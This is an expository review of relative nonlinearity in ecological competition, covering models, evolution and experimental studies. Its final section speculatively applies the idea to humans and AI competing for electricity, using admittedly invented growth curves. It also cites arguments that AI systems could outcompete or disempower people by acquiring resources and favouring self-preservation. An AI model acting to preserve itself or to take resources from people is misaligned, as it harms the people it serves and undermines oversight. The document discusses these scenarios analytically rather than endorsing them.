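Consumer 1 causes cycles only if its death rate is below a threshold. Abrams and Holt set the death rate at 80, 50 and 20 per cent of that threshold, and set a₁ and a₂ to 1. A lower death rate gives consumer 1 a lower R*. The table shows the bandwidths they found, with the highest R* that consumer 2 can have, as a multiple of consumer 1's, in brackets:

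| b | Death rate at 80% of threshold | At 50% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.004 (1.05) | 0.006 (1.12) | 0.003 (1.19) |
| 2.5 | 0.064 (1.31) | 0.077 (1.71) | 0.039 (2.05) |
| 5 | 0.232 (2.02) | 0.199 (2.99) | 0.100 (4.24) |
| 10 | 0.430 (3.27) | 0.317 (5.58) | 0.135 (7.88) |

Each multiple is the bandwidth divided by R₁*, plus 1. For example, when b is 10 the threshold is 0.0818, and 80 per cent of that is 0.0655. R₁* is then 0.0655/(1 − 10 × 0.0655) = 0.189. The resource averages 0.189 + 0.430 = 0.619 during consumer 1's cycle, which is 3.27 times R₁*.

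The mechanism can offset a very large difference in R* if consumer 1 saturates early, but a difference of only 5 to 19 per cent if it saturates late. The largest multiple, 7.88, occurs where consumer 1 needs only 2 per cent of the carrying capacity, not where the bandwidth is widest. Even a competitor that needs 15 per cent then needs many times as much as consumer 1.

Abrams and Holt cite five studies that estimated b at 5 or more in natural or semi-natural conditions. They add that such measurements are scarce and that laboratory feeding curves may differ greatly from those in the wild.

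They judged whether these bandwidths are wide by comparing them with the effect of dividing up resources, in a model where two consumers share two resources and each prefers a different one. To match the bandwidth in the bottom right of the table, each consumer would have to eat its preferred resource about seven times as fast as the other. To match the top left, a difference of about 7 per cent would be enough.

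### A higher R* does not mean a worse competitor overall

These multiples describe differences in R* only. Suppose consumer 1 has a b of 10 and an R* of 0.189, and consumer 2 has an R* of 0.6, more than three times as high. If the resource stayed at 0.189, consumer 2 would decline at a rate of 0.41. But when the resource is at its carrying capacity, consumer 2 grows at a rate of 0.40 and consumer 1 at only 0.025. Consumer 2 can persist despite its higher R* because it grows about 16 times as fast when the resource is abundant.

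Consumer 2 could also invade if its births and deaths were both a hundredth as fast. Its R* would still be 0.6, so the average resource level of 0.619 would still be enough for it. It would now grow more slowly than consumer 1 at carrying capacity, but it would also decline far more slowly when the resource ran out.

In both cases, consumer 2 does better than consumer 1 at some of the resource levels that occur. A competitor that does worse at all of them fails the dominance test in step one, so a wide bandwidth for another pair is no evidence that fluctuations could allow it to persist.

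### When the second consumer also saturates

The wide bandwidths above depend on consumer 2 having a straight growth curve. Abrams and Holt also gave consumer 2 a saturating curve, with saturation parameter b₂, in a version of the model where a few prey keep arriving from outside. Consumer 1 had a b of 10 and an R* of 0.1.

| b₂ | Bandwidth of consumer 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
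| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 |

Consumer 2's R* can be up to 3.6 times consumer 1's with a straight curve, and up to 2.1 times with a b₂ of 1. If b₂ is 2 or 3, consumer 2 also causes cycles when it is alone with the prey. These cycles harm consumer 1 more than consumer 2, so consumer 1 can invade only if its R* is lower than consumer 2's by some margin. The bandwidth therefore narrows at both ends.

Even with b₂ at 3, consumer 2 catches 2.75 times as many prey as consumer 1 when prey are at carrying capacity. Abrams and Holt conclude that two saturating consumers need very different curves to coexist over a wide range of R* values. The predators in Church and colleagues' proof, for example, differed in R* by only 2.5 per cent.

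The bandwidth widens if consumer 2's growth curve bends upwards, because consumer 2 then gains from fluctuations. The curve might bend upwards if animals searched harder when food was plentiful. When Abrams and Holt made consumer 2's feeding rate proportional to R², its bandwidth covered 40 to 50 per cent of the R* values at which it could survive alone, across much of the range of consumer 1 death rates they tried.

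How the prey respond to crowding matters less. When consumer 1 had a b of 10 and an R* of 0.1, consumer 2 could have an R* of at most 0.40 if crowding slowed the prey's growth even at low numbers, and at most 0.52 if crowding had little effect until the prey were near their carrying capacity.

Most competitors also differ somewhat in diet. Abrams and Holt found that when each consumer ate its preferred prey three times as fast as the other prey, cycles added little to the range of R* values that allows coexistence. The difference in diet already makes that range wide, and having two kinds of food makes cycles smaller or stops them. When each consumer ate its preferred prey only 1.5 times as fast, cycles usually widened the range more than the difference in diet did. The mechanism therefore matters most for competitors with similar diets but very different growth curves.

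### The danger of extinction in deep troughs

The largest multiples also depend on extreme cycles. When consumer 1 saturates early and has a low R*, the prey can fall many orders of magnitude below their carrying capacity before recovering. This recovery is possible in the model because population size is continuous. A modeled population with a carrying capacity of 10 million could recover from a hundred-millionth of that number, which is a tenth of an animal, but a real population would already be extinct. Abrams and Holt doubt that species could persist through such cycles.

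They therefore tested two changes that keep the troughs shallower. In one, new prey arrive at a steady rate, as they might from a refuge that predators cannot reach. In the other, consumer 1 has a sigmoid response, which means that its feeding rate rises slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off. The formula for its feeding rate is:

aR²/(η + R + bR²)

A consumer like this catches very few prey when they are rare. The prey then tend to fall no lower than roughly η, so a larger η gives them more protection. The table shows how both changes reduce the bandwidth when b is 10, again with the highest multiple of R₁* in brackets:

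| Change to the model | None | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of prey, at 1% or 10% of the prey population's maximum growth (d₁ about 0.04) | 0.32 (5.6) | 0.20 (4.0) | 0.07 (2.1) |
| Sigmoid response, with η of 0.01 or 0.1 (d₁ about 0.065) | 0.43 (3.3) | 0.29 (2.5) | 0.13 (1.5) |

The protection can also stop the cycles. When prey arrive at the higher rate, a consumer 1 that needs only 4 per cent of the carrying capacity no longer causes cycles, so consumer 2 cannot persist. The multiple of 7.88 in the first table, which requires a consumer 1 that needs only 2 per cent, is no longer possible either. A multiple between 1.5 and 4 is therefore a more realistic guide to what cycles can offset, and even that requires consumer 1 to saturate very early and consumer 2 to hardly saturate.

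### How many species the mechanism can support

Johnson and Hastings report Chesson's 1994 result that, in a system with a single competitive factor such as one shared resource, relative nonlinearity can support only one species in addition to the one that would win under constant conditions. A third species cannot coexist with them because the species can divide only the factor's average and its variance.

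More factors can fluctuate in more ways. Two resources can each vary, and they can also rise and fall together or in opposition, which their covariance measures. L factors have L(L + 1)/2 variances and covariances over time and the same number across space. Johnson and Hastings treat each of these as a separate factor and conclude that relative nonlinearity can support at most L(L + 1) species. For three resources, the limit would be 12 species, or 6 if the resources varied only over time.

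It is an upper bound, and Johnson and Hastings say it is unclear how to build a concrete model that reaches the bound, or whether such a model would resemble any real community.

Chesson's limit assumes that only the average and variance of the fluctuations affect growth, as in the approximation from step one. Growth curves with more complicated shapes can respond to other features, such as how long shortages last compared with gluts, so the limit doesn't conflict with Zicarelli's 1975 proof that any number of species can coexist on one living resource. But simulations by Abrams and Holt suggest that differences in the shape of feeding curves alone are unlikely to keep more than three species together.

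Abrams and Holt attribute this to how the cycles arise. The most efficient consumer causes them, and the other species hardly affect that consumer. The other species therefore have little effect on the fluctuations that decide the competition between them, much as if those fluctuations were imposed from outside. This makes relative nonlinearity alone a poor explanation for the coexistence of dozens of plankton species in one lake. Abrams and Holt suggest that it could still contribute to diversity over a larger area if different pairs of species coexisted in different habitats.

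### Whether evolution preserves the difference

Even two species well within their bandwidth may not stay there, because natural selection can change their growth curves. Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity*, investigated whether selection preserves the differences needed for coexistence.

They modelled populations whose generations do not overlap, as in many annual plants and insects, with a constant supply of resources. The resource does not appear in the equations. The room left below a shared carrying capacity, K, takes its place. In the main model, each species' numbers change every generation by a factor of

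(1 − d)r/(1 + (r − 1)(N/K)ˢ)

Here N is the total number of individuals of both species, r is the number of offspring each individual would have without crowding, and d is the fraction lost to other causes. The exponent s sets how sharply a species responds to crowding. A species with a high s grows faster when N is below K but declines faster when N is above K. When r is 5 and d is 0.05, a population with an s above about 2.5 fluctuates without any outside disturbance.

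Many pairs with one low and one high value of s coexisted. Some lasted up to 10,000 times as long as pairs of identical species, whose numbers drifted until one died out. Hartig and colleagues also let s mutate in a stable pair that started at 0.9 and 5.4. Both species soon evolved out of the range that allowed coexistence. One died out, and the other settled at an intermediate value of s, close to the point where fluctuations begin. A species with this intermediate value can invade a population of either specialist, and neither specialist can invade it.

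Two specialists could persist only when the researchers made intermediate species grow poorly. They had to tune this penalty carefully, and other values of r and d would have required a different one. They could not think of a natural process that would produce such a penalty across a wide range of environments. They suggest this may help explain why ecologists have found so few examples of coexistence by relative nonlinearity, but they consider the difficulty of detecting it an equally likely reason.

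These results do not cover overlapping generations or prey that grow back gradually, so they leave out the predators in the Armstrong–McGehee model. Kisdi and Liu studied such predators in 2006. *Evolutionary branching and long-term coexistence of cycling predators* (Geritz, Kisdi and Yan, 2007) describes and extends that earlier model.

Both predators in the model have saturating responses and share one prey species that grows logistically. They have the same death rate and are equally good at catching prey, but differ in handling time, the time a predator spends on each prey animal before it hunts again. A predator with a longer handling time saturates earlier but extracts more food from each animal. Kisdi and Liu assumed that the extra food follows a smooth curve of diminishing returns. Two predators with different handling times could coexist at first, but they always evolved towards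 the same handling time, and coexistence ended. The proof holds even if mutations have large effects, but only for that curve.

Geritz and colleagues call the choice of curve the least supported assumption of the model, so they also considered other shapes. Coexistence can survive evolution if a predator gains food from each prey in two steps. For example, an insect predator might eat the flight muscles in its prey's thorax, gain nothing while it opens the abdomen, and then gain again from the contents. Some predators then evolve to eat only the thorax and move on, which works better when prey are abundant, while others evolve to eat both parts, which works better when prey are scarce. In the numerical example, the predator that stops early has an R* 40 per cent higher than its rival's, and both persist.

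A single ancestor could not have split into those two predators by small mutations. It would have evolved towards one handling time and stayed there, so the second type would have to arrive from elsewhere. Geritz and colleagues found that such a split is possible with other curves, but only within a narrow range of shapes. Hartig and colleagues also point out that species could evolve different strategies in isolation and coexist for a time after they meet. The mechanism may therefore be more likely to keep immigrants in a community than to produce new species within it.

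Other forms of coexistence in fluctuating environments may withstand evolution better. In *Species packing in eco-evolutionary models of seasonally fluctuating environments*, Kremer and Klausmeier (2017) identified ecologically and evolutionarily stable communities whose members prefer different environmental conditions.

Evolution can also help if it is fast enough to keep up with the fluctuations. *Rapid evolution promotes fluctuation-dependent species coexistence* (2021) shows that such evolution can widen the range of conditions in which competitors coexist. In the paper's model, the species with the higher R* adapts as resource levels change, which helps make up for its disadvantage.

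## What experiments and field studies have measured

Researchers have estimated relative nonlinearity in at least six sets of competitors, from yeasts to grassland plants. In three, the term describes how species respond to fluctuations in a shared nutrient or in crowding. In the other three, it has the second meaning from step four and describes how species respond when competition coefficients change with rainfall. Every estimate depends on a fitted model, because nobody can directly observe the separate parts of an invasion growth rate.

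### Microbes that share one nutrient

For the most direct test, Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018) collected four species of nectar-dwelling yeast from sticky monkeyflowers in California (*Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*). The yeasts compete for amino acids. Sugar is so plentiful in nectar that it affects the yeasts mainly through osmotic stress, which some species tolerate better than others.

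Letten and colleagues first grew each species alone in more than 1,100 tiny cultures, at three sugar concentrations (10, 30 and 50 per cent) and at least eight concentrations of amino acids. They fitted a Monod curve for each species at each sugar level. They then grew each of the six pairs together for 24 days, moving a fifth of each culture into fresh nectar every 48 hours, much as a pollinator carries yeast to a new flower. To maintain its numbers, a species had to multiply fivefold between transfers, an average growth rate of 0.034 per hour. Sugar either stayed at one of the three levels or switched between 10 and 50 per cent at each transfer.

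Amino acids, the shared nutrient, arrived in a pulse at every transfer, so their concentration fluctuated even in the treatments with constant sugar. The fitted model predicted that these fluctuations alone would not allow any pair of yeasts to coexist at any constant sugar level, but that two pairs would coexist when sugar varied.

The best-studied pair is *Metschnikowia reukaufii* and *Metschnikowia koreensis*. If amino acids arrived steadily and sugar stayed at its average, *M. reukaufii* would win because it has the lower average R*. Pulses favour *M. koreensis*, whose growth curve bends less when averaged over the sugar levels. They help *M. koreensis* when it invades more than they harm *M. reukaufii* when it invades, so relative nonlinearity is stabilizing on average. But the effect is so strong that, with relative nonlinearity alone, *M. koreensis* would exclude *M. reukaufii*. In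 the terms of step four, the competitive gap lay below the lower limit of the coexistence window.

The storage effect offset the disadvantage of *M. reukaufii*. The growth of *M. koreensis* depends heavily on sugar, so when it is common it competes hardest in the conditions that suit it. A rare *M. reukaufii* can benefit from the other conditions, when competition is weaker. A rare *M. koreensis* benefits little in this way, because *M. reukaufii* is less sensitive to sugar. In the model, therefore, *M. koreensis* needed relative nonlinearity to invade, and *M. reukaufii* needed the storage effect.

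The outcomes of the mixed cultures matched the model's predictions in 20 of the 24 combinations of species pair and sugar treatment (83 per cent). The model had predicted that the species would not coexist in 22 of the 24, so the match rate mainly reflects success at predicting exclusion. It had predicted coexistence in the other two and was correct for one of them.

Three of the four failures involved the other pair that the model predicted would coexist, *Metschnikowia gruessii* and *Starmerella bombicola*. When sugar varied, *M. gruessii* excluded *S. bombicola*. It did the same at a constant 10 per cent sugar, even though *S. bombicola* was the more efficient competitor for amino acids there. At 50 per cent, neither survived. Letten and colleagues suspect that these two species affect each other in some way besides using up nutrients. The fourth failure was at 50 per cent sugar, where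 *M. koreensis* recovered after *M. reukaufii* had nearly excluded it. In one culture *M. koreensis* went on to exclude *M. reukaufii*, perhaps because it had evolved during the experiment.

When sugar varied, *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* both survived in three of four cultures. Three months later, Letten and colleagues repeated that treatment in eight more. Both species were present in all eight until day 16 but in only four at day 24, so both survived in seven of the twelve cultures overall. The late losses could be slow exclusion or chance extinction in cultures of only ten microlitres, and the experiment was too short to distinguish the two.

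The finding about *M. koreensis* is more secure than the one about *M. reukaufii*. Letten and colleagues first compared invader and resident without scaling factors, which left out the rise in average amino acid levels caused by pulses. When they repeated the calculation with scaling factors, the contribution of relative nonlinearity to *M. koreensis* rose by 25 per cent. The storage effect still supplied almost a quarter of *M. reukaufii*'s invasion growth rate, but in this calculation the species could invade without it.

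A second laboratory experiment, with diatoms, had a different result. In 2005, Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez grew *Fragilaria crotonensis* and *Cyclotella pseudostelligera* in chemostats where both needed silicate. Only one species persisted at a constant temperature, but both persisted when the temperature rose and fell between 12 and 24°C over 60 days. They attributed coexistence to the storage effect and ruled out relative nonlinearity because the diatoms did not generate resource fluctuations themselves. In 2016, Ellner and colleagues pointed out that this reason was insufficient, since temperature changes can also make the resource fluctuate.

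In their later reanalysis, Ellner and colleagues divided each diatom's advantage over the resident into six parts, in growth per day:

| Part of the invasion growth rate | *Fragilaria* invading | *Cyclotella* invading |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | −0.031 | +0.041 |
| Change in average silicate | +0.020 | +0.001 |
| Fluctuating temperature alone | +0.092 | −0.037 |
| Fluctuating silicate alone | −0.014 | −0.001 |
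| Interaction of the two, without covariance | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Covariance of the two (storage effect) | +0.038 | +0.003 |
| Invasion growth rate | +0.061 | +0.007 |

Only the silicate row measures relative nonlinearity of competition. The mechanism would contribute only 0.006 to *Fragilaria* and nothing to *Cyclotella*, even if the whole change in average silicate were also attributed to it.

*Fragilaria* depends on temperature fluctuations. They lower the average growth of *Cyclotella*, whose maximum division rate falls steeply in warm water, whereas *Fragilaria* tolerates warmth well. *Cyclotella* can return because its half-saturation constant for silicate is lower, at 0.14 micromolar compared with 0.25 for *Fragilaria*.

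The observed coexistence is also less certain than it seems, because contamination left reliable data for only one temperature cycle. A rare *Cyclotella* population growing at 0.007 per day would take about 100 days to double, so a single 60-day cycle could hardly show whether it was recovering. The evidence that it can recover comes mainly from the model.

### Crowding in a species-rich grassland

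Field ecologists can rarely measure a growth curve for every resource that plants share, so they often use crowding instead. *Fluctuation-independent niche differentiation and relative non-linearity drive coexistence* (Zepeda and Martorell, 2019) reports a study of this kind from a semi-arid grassland in Oaxaca, Mexico, where annual rainfall has ranged from 196 to 961 millimetres. Zepeda and Martorell recorded the plants in 4,000 squares, each 10 centimetres across, every year for 13 years, and fitted a population model for each of the 19 most common species. Competition coefficients stayed constant in these models, while the number of neighbours and each species' intrinsic growth rate varied from year to year.

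This use of relative nonlinearity is close to Chesson's, because growth is a nonlinear function of the amount of competition, which fluctuates. But competition here includes every effect neighbours have on one another, so the result does not identify a shared resource.

Zepeda and Martorell found positive invasion growth rates in 17 of the 19 species. The largest contribution came from differences between species that don't depend on fluctuations, which made plants compete much more strongly with their own species than with others. Relative nonlinearity made the second-largest contribution. They plot the contributions on a scale from −0.1 to 0.3 per year. The contribution of relative nonlinearity was positive for about a third of the species, negative for another third and close to zero for the rest.

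Those positive values do not establish that the mechanism stabilized the community, because Delta N can be positive for some species and negative for others when fluctuations merely change their ranking (see step four). The data suggest that this was much of what happened, since the species that gained most from relative nonlinearity tended to gain least from the differences unrelated to fluctuations (rank correlation −0.57). The mechanism therefore helped species at greater risk of exclusion, but this could be an equalizing effect rather than a stabilizing one.

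Zepeda and Martorell estimated relative nonlinearity both with Chesson's approximation and by comparing simulations with and without variable weather after removing the storage effect. The two sets of estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. However, residents in the simulations could adjust to constant weather, so the simulation estimates mix direct and indirect effects of fluctuation. The simulated populations were steady under constant weather, so self-generated cycles played no part.

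The storage effect was negligible by the first method and strongly negative for a few species by the second. Most species did well in the same years, probably the wet ones, which weakens the storage effect. The grassland also met the conditions under which relative nonlinearity is strong in Yuan and Chesson's lottery model. In particular, the growth of annuals varied more from year to year than that of perennials.

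The doctoral thesis that includes the study, *Variabilidad climática y mantenimiento de la diversidad vegetal en un pastizal* (Zepeda Martínez, 2021), also examines whether relative nonlinearity depends on how closely related the species are. Relative nonlinearity was strong among close relatives and among distant ones, but not among species of intermediate relatedness. Zepeda Martínez suggests that populations of close relatives rise and fall together, which makes competition fluctuate more, while distant relatives differ more in how they respond to competition. Relatedness made almost no difference for pairs of species, but its influence grew as more species interacted.

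### Competition that changes with the rain

Three experiments on annual plants instead tested whether species benefit when the strength of competition varies from year to year. In each, researchers grew plants under several rainfall treatments, fitted seed production and competition coefficients for each treatment, and simulated a long run of wet and dry years.

Hallett and colleagues studied a grass, *Avena barbata*, and a broad-leaved plant, *Erodium botrys*, at a research station in California's Sierra Nevada foothills. In the 2014–15 growing season, they used removable roofs to create four treatments: dry throughout, dry in autumn, dry in spring, and wet throughout. They sowed the two species in different proportions and densities in 160 small plots. *Avena* could invade under all four treatments, but *Erodium* could invade only where the autumn was dry.

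*Avena* and *Erodium* both had positive growth rates when rare in a simulation based on 72 years of local rainfall. Variation in competition coefficients greatly benefited *Erodium* and slightly harmed *Avena*, while the interaction term, which includes the storage effect, helped *Avena* and slightly harmed *Erodium*. Hallett and colleagues show the sizes of these terms in a chart but don't give numbers. They conclude that *Erodium* needs variable rainfall to persist, but they also write that both species had positive growth rates when rare "under average historical conditions", which would mean that variation strengthened coexistence but wasn't necessary for it.

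Much of *Erodium*'s apparent gain from variation in competition also depends on very uncertain estimates from the dry-autumn treatment. In that treatment, its estimated seed production without neighbours was 157 seeds per plant (standard error 835), and the estimated coefficient for competition from *Avena* was 0.22 (standard error 1.30). Only 12 per cent of the historical years had dry autumns, but they contribute nearly two-thirds of *Erodium*'s average competition coefficient of about 0.04. In the simulation with constant competition, *Erodium* faces that average every year. When competition varies, it faces a coefficient of only 0.01 in half of all years.

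In fits like this, a high estimate of seed production can be offset by a high estimate of competition, so the model may predict *Erodium*'s growth among neighbours better than it estimates either parameter. But the division into terms depends on each estimate separately. Hallett and colleagues recalculated the terms with each of the four replicates left out in turn, which tests the influence of any one block of plots but not the influence of the season, because all the blocks shared it.

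Two years later, several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment at the same station and got a very different result. *Fitness differences override variation-dependent coexistence mechanisms in California grasslands* (Muehleisen, White and colleagues, 2025) compared two native wildflowers, California poppy and California goldfields, with three introduced grasses, *Avena fatua*, *Bromus hordeaceus* and *Vulpia myuros*. Half of the 16 main plots had a dry autumn and half a wet one. No pair could coexist. In some pairs one species won, and in others whichever arrived first would keep the other out.

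They report the terms as yearly growth rates, averaged over all combinations of invader and resident:

| Term | All five species as invaders | Without *V. myuros* as invader |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | −1.09 ± 0.43 | not stated |
| Varying competition coefficients | +0.14 ± 0.33 | −0.42 ± 0.22 |
| Varying seed production | −0.14 ± 0.06 | not stated |
| Interaction, including the storage effect | +0.09 ± 0.28 | +0.51 ± 0.24 |

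At an average log growth rate of −1.09, a rare species would shrink to 34 per cent of its numbers each year. The fluctuation terms together add 0.092, raising this to 37 per cent. Species varied widely around these averages, with constant conditions favouring *A. fatua* by 0.89 and disadvantaging California poppy by 3.06.

The positive average for varying competition comes entirely from *V. myuros*. As an invader, this grass gained 2.37 from varying competition, enough to multiply its growth factor by more than ten, and lost 1.61 through the interaction term. Competition involving *V. myuros* was about ten times weaker in the dry treatment than in the wet one. Varying competition was harmful on average for the other four species. The standard error for all five species is more than twice the estimate, so the sign of the average is uncertain.

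Muehleisen and colleagues give several reasons why rainfall might matter more than they found. The study season was wetter than average, and even the sheltered plots were no drier than a typical dry year. Their model also used the same germination rate in wet and dry years, so it could not show any benefit from seeds that wait for suitable weather. Even so, *A. fatua* won or persisted in both treatments, and they doubt that variable germination would limit it much.

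A greenhouse experiment in southern China gave the most favourable result. Lin and Chu grew eight annual species from old fields in Guangdong under four rainfall regimes, which they chose from 120 years of local records. In simulations, two of the 28 possible pairs of species coexisted under constant average rainfall, and seven coexisted when the regimes followed one another in their historical order.

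Lin and Chu then removed one kind of variation at a time. Holding the competition coefficients at their averages ended coexistence in "four of the five coexisting pairs", while holding the species' direct responses to rain at their averages changed no outcomes. Earlier, they report seven coexisting pairs, not five. The five may be the pairs that coexisted only when rainfall varied, since seven minus two is five, but Lin and Chu do not say so. The abstract of the research paper, *Interannual rainfall variability promotes species coexistence primarily through relative nonlinearity* (2026), ranks the terms in the same order, without counts, and adds that the interaction term tended to work against coexistence.

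The choice of equation can influence results like these. Lin and Chu used the Ricker model, in which seed production falls exponentially as competition increases. The logarithm of seed production therefore falls in a straight line, so for a plant with no surviving seeds in the soil, varying the competition coefficient around the same average would not change average growth if the number of neighbours stayed constant. In the equation that the two Californian studies used, the same variation always raises average growth. Ellner and colleagues warned about this general problem in 2016. The effect of variation depends on how sharply a curve bends, but researchers often choose the type of curve by habit or because it predicts growth well, neither of which guarantees the right bend.

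### Where the results conflict

The table compares the six studies. The third column gives what fluctuates in the term that each study calls relative nonlinearity.

| Study | Competitors | What fluctuates | Result for that term | Evidence of coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letten and colleagues | Four yeasts | Amino acids | Essential for *M. koreensis* against *M. reukaufii* | One pair, in 7 of 12 cultures after 24 days |
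| Ellner and colleagues, reanalysing 2005 data | Two diatoms | Silicate | −0.014 and −0.001 per day | Observed, with one reliable 60-day cycle |
| Zepeda and Martorell | 19 grassland plants | Crowding | Positive for a third of species, negative for a third | Species found together for 13 years; model predicts that 17 persist |
| Hallett and colleagues | One grass, one forb | Competition coefficients | Large benefit to *Erodium*, slight harm to *Avena* | Simulated from one season |
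| Muehleisen and colleagues | Five annual plants | Competition coefficients | +0.14 per year, or −0.42 without *V. myuros* as invader | None predicted |
| Lin and Chu | Eight annual plants | Competition coefficients | Largest positive term | Seven pairs in simulations |

The contrast between the yeasts and the diatoms is a real difference between organisms. Both studies measured growth at different levels of one shared nutrient to find out what its fluctuations contributed. The yeasts' nutrient varied widely because every transfer replenished it. Silicate flowed steadily into the diatoms' chemostats, and its level varied only when the diatoms' growth changed with temperature. It hardly varied when *Fragilaria* was the resident.

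The results from California and China also conflict on whether variation in competition helps species coexist, a question that researchers framed in the same way in all three experiments. This variation was the main support for coexistence in Guangdong and for *Erodium*, but it harmed most of the species that Muehleisen and colleagues tested. Differences in species, weather and equations could all be responsible. Muehleisen and colleagues suggest that *Erodium* and *Avena barbata*, which both come from Eurasia and the Mediterranean, may have evolved to divide up wet and dry years, whereas California's native wildflowers have had little time to adapt to the introduced grasses.

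Other apparent conflicts come from differences in definition. The negative silicate term for the diatoms does not contradict the positive competition term in Guangdong, because one describes a response to silicate and the other a response to competition. The interaction terms are also hard to compare. In the plant experiments, they combine the storage effect with a second part that arises when two factors vary independently. For *Fragilaria*, the storage effect was +0.038 and the second part was −0.045. Their sum, −0.007, would have looked like a slightly harmful storage effect, even though the storage effect was helping. Lin and Chu's negative interaction term is therefore not evidence that the storage effect worked against coexistence in their plants.

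The studies also differ in how much coexistence anyone observed. The yeasts and diatoms lived together briefly. The Oaxacan plants lived together for years, although the model predicted that two of them would die out. One of those two, *Stenandrium dulce*, grows only in deep, moist soil where the other species are uncommon, and the model did not include differences in soil. The three rainfall experiments followed plants for a single growing season, so their coexisting pairs are only predicted to coexist.

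### Is relative nonlinearity usually weak?

Letten and colleagues present their yeast results as a refutation of the common assumption among ecologists that relative nonlinearity is too weak to matter. The results do show that it is not always negligible. According to the fitted model, it was at least as large as the storage effect in some pairs and large enough to reverse the outcome of competition. In the four pairs that the model predicted would not coexist, relative nonlinearity greatly narrowed the competitive gap, while the storage effect did little or nothing to narrow it.

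We can't tell from these studies whether relative nonlinearity is usually weak. Only three of them measured the response to a shared nutrient or to crowding. Letten and colleagues chose nectar yeasts partly because they expected both relative nonlinearity and the storage effect to operate there, and they gave the yeasts a nutrient supply that rose and crashed every two days. A strong effect under those conditions is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in an average lake or meadow.

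Evidence from other communities suggests that fluctuations of any kind often contribute less to coexistence than other mechanisms. Ellner, Adler and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, found that mechanisms unrelated to fluctuations contributed more in a sagebrush steppe than variation over time did. But a small total effect can include large effects that offset each other. For *V. myuros*, the two largest fluctuation terms, +2.37 and −1.61, partly cancelled.

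Identifying relative nonlinearity by elimination is also unsafe. In 2016, Ellner and colleagues found that the storage effect was tiny for all four dominant species in the sagebrush steppe. Yet one of them, the shrub *Artemisia tripartita*, declined slowly to extinction in the model without environmental variation. They concluded that some other fluctuation-dependent mechanism must be helping it. It could be relative nonlinearity, but the diatom results show that it could also be a curved response to the environment itself.

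The evidence better supports the narrower claim that relative nonlinearity seldom maintains coexistence on its own. When only the nutrient fluctuated, the yeast model predicted no coexisting pairs. In the Oaxacan grassland, the mechanism contributed less than differences that do not depend on fluctuations, and it seems to have mostly helped species that were otherwise at a disadvantage. These results agree with Chesson's view that relative nonlinearity mainly modifies other mechanisms. But none of the six studies measured competitors that generate their own cycles, for which theory predicts some of the mechanism's strongest effects.

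Letten and colleagues varied the sugar but never removed the pulses of amino acids, so the conclusion that *M. koreensis* depends on those pulses comes from the model. A more direct test, also possible with these yeasts, would be to supply amino acids steadily while still switching the sugar. *M. koreensis* should then die out. If it survived, the model would have overestimated the importance of relative nonlinearity in the clearest case so far.

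## Applying the test to humans and AI systems

No published work appears to apply relative nonlinearity to humans and AI, though other authors have modelled them as competitors for shared resources. The application here is original reasoning, and its growth curves are made up.

### Earlier models of the competition

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents the starkest version, assuming that an agent with stronger technology can take everything from a weaker one. Under this assumption, a superior AI takes all the resources unless it wants less than the total available.

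In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Korinek (2018) instead has humans and machines obtain resources through markets. Supporting more machines leaves less for people while the machines are unproductive, but it can increase the human population once they are productive enough. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a bleaker prospect in which superintelligent entities command a growing share of scarce resources and most people fall below subsistence.

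Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even if no AI ever seized power, AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. This resembles the R* rule because in both cases the winner is the competitor that can keep growing when the resource is too scarce, or too expensive, for the other.

The argument also has evolutionary versions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Hendrycks (2023) on how competition among developers can favour AI systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. The blog post *The Limits to AIs* applies the exclusion principle to land, which AI would use for solar panels and people would use for farming. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *Have you read Drexler's CAIS proposal?* asked whether people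 might coexist with several superintelligent AIs much as plankton species coexist with one another.

Relative nonlinearity is one way humans and AI systems could coexist, but it needs a resource that fluctuates. Some models exclude such fluctuations by assumption. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025), for example, holds society's total resources constant.

### The shared resource and the meaning of growth

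Electricity is the best candidate for the shared resource because both people and AI systems need it, and its availability varies with the weather, equipment failures and demand. Land is a poor candidate because the amount hardly changes. Income rises and falls with the economy, but wages, ownership and taxes determine who receives it, so people and AI do not draw on one common pool.

In the ecological models, R is the amount of resource still available to any competitor. For electricity, R can stand for how easily a user can get more power. High prices and blackouts both mean a low R.

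For AI, growth can mean the rate at which working computing capacity increases, after subtracting hardware that fails or is retired. Lo and Zhao also count AI in fixed units of computing power.

Growth is harder to define for humans. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a Malthusian age in which people multiplied until an extra worker produced just enough to live on. Subsistence then worked like an R*. Today richer people do not generally have more children, so a better measure is the change in the number of people who can afford what they need to live.

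### Two opposed cases

Suppose first that people are thrifty. They need little power and gain little from extra, while AI gains in proportion to whatever it gets. With growth measured per year:

people: 0.06R/(R + 20) − 0.03

AI: 0.001R − 0.03

Now suppose instead that AI is fragile. Its hardware fails without steady power, while people endure shortages with smaller losses:

people: 0.0005R − 0.015

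AI: 0.4R/(R + 20) − 0.2

The table gives growth rates in per cent a year for both cases:

| Power available | Thrifty people | Their AI rival | Fragile AI | Its human rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 25 | +0.33 | −0.50 | +2.22 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1.80 | −2.50 | −12.00 | −1.25 |
| 80 | +1.80 | +5.00 | +12.00 | +2.50 |
| Average of 5 and 80 | 0 | +1.25 | 0 | +0.63 |

People have an R* of 20 and their AI rival has an R* of 30, so people win if power is steady. If power alternates between 5 and 80, people's average growth is only zero, and AI can invade. The fluctuations hurt people because they gain little from a glut and lose a lot in a shortage.

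If AI then became dominant, it would hold average power at 30. People could recover only if power varied by less than about 22 on either side of that average. Thrifty people can therefore coexist with AI only if a dominant AI keeps the power supply fairly steady.

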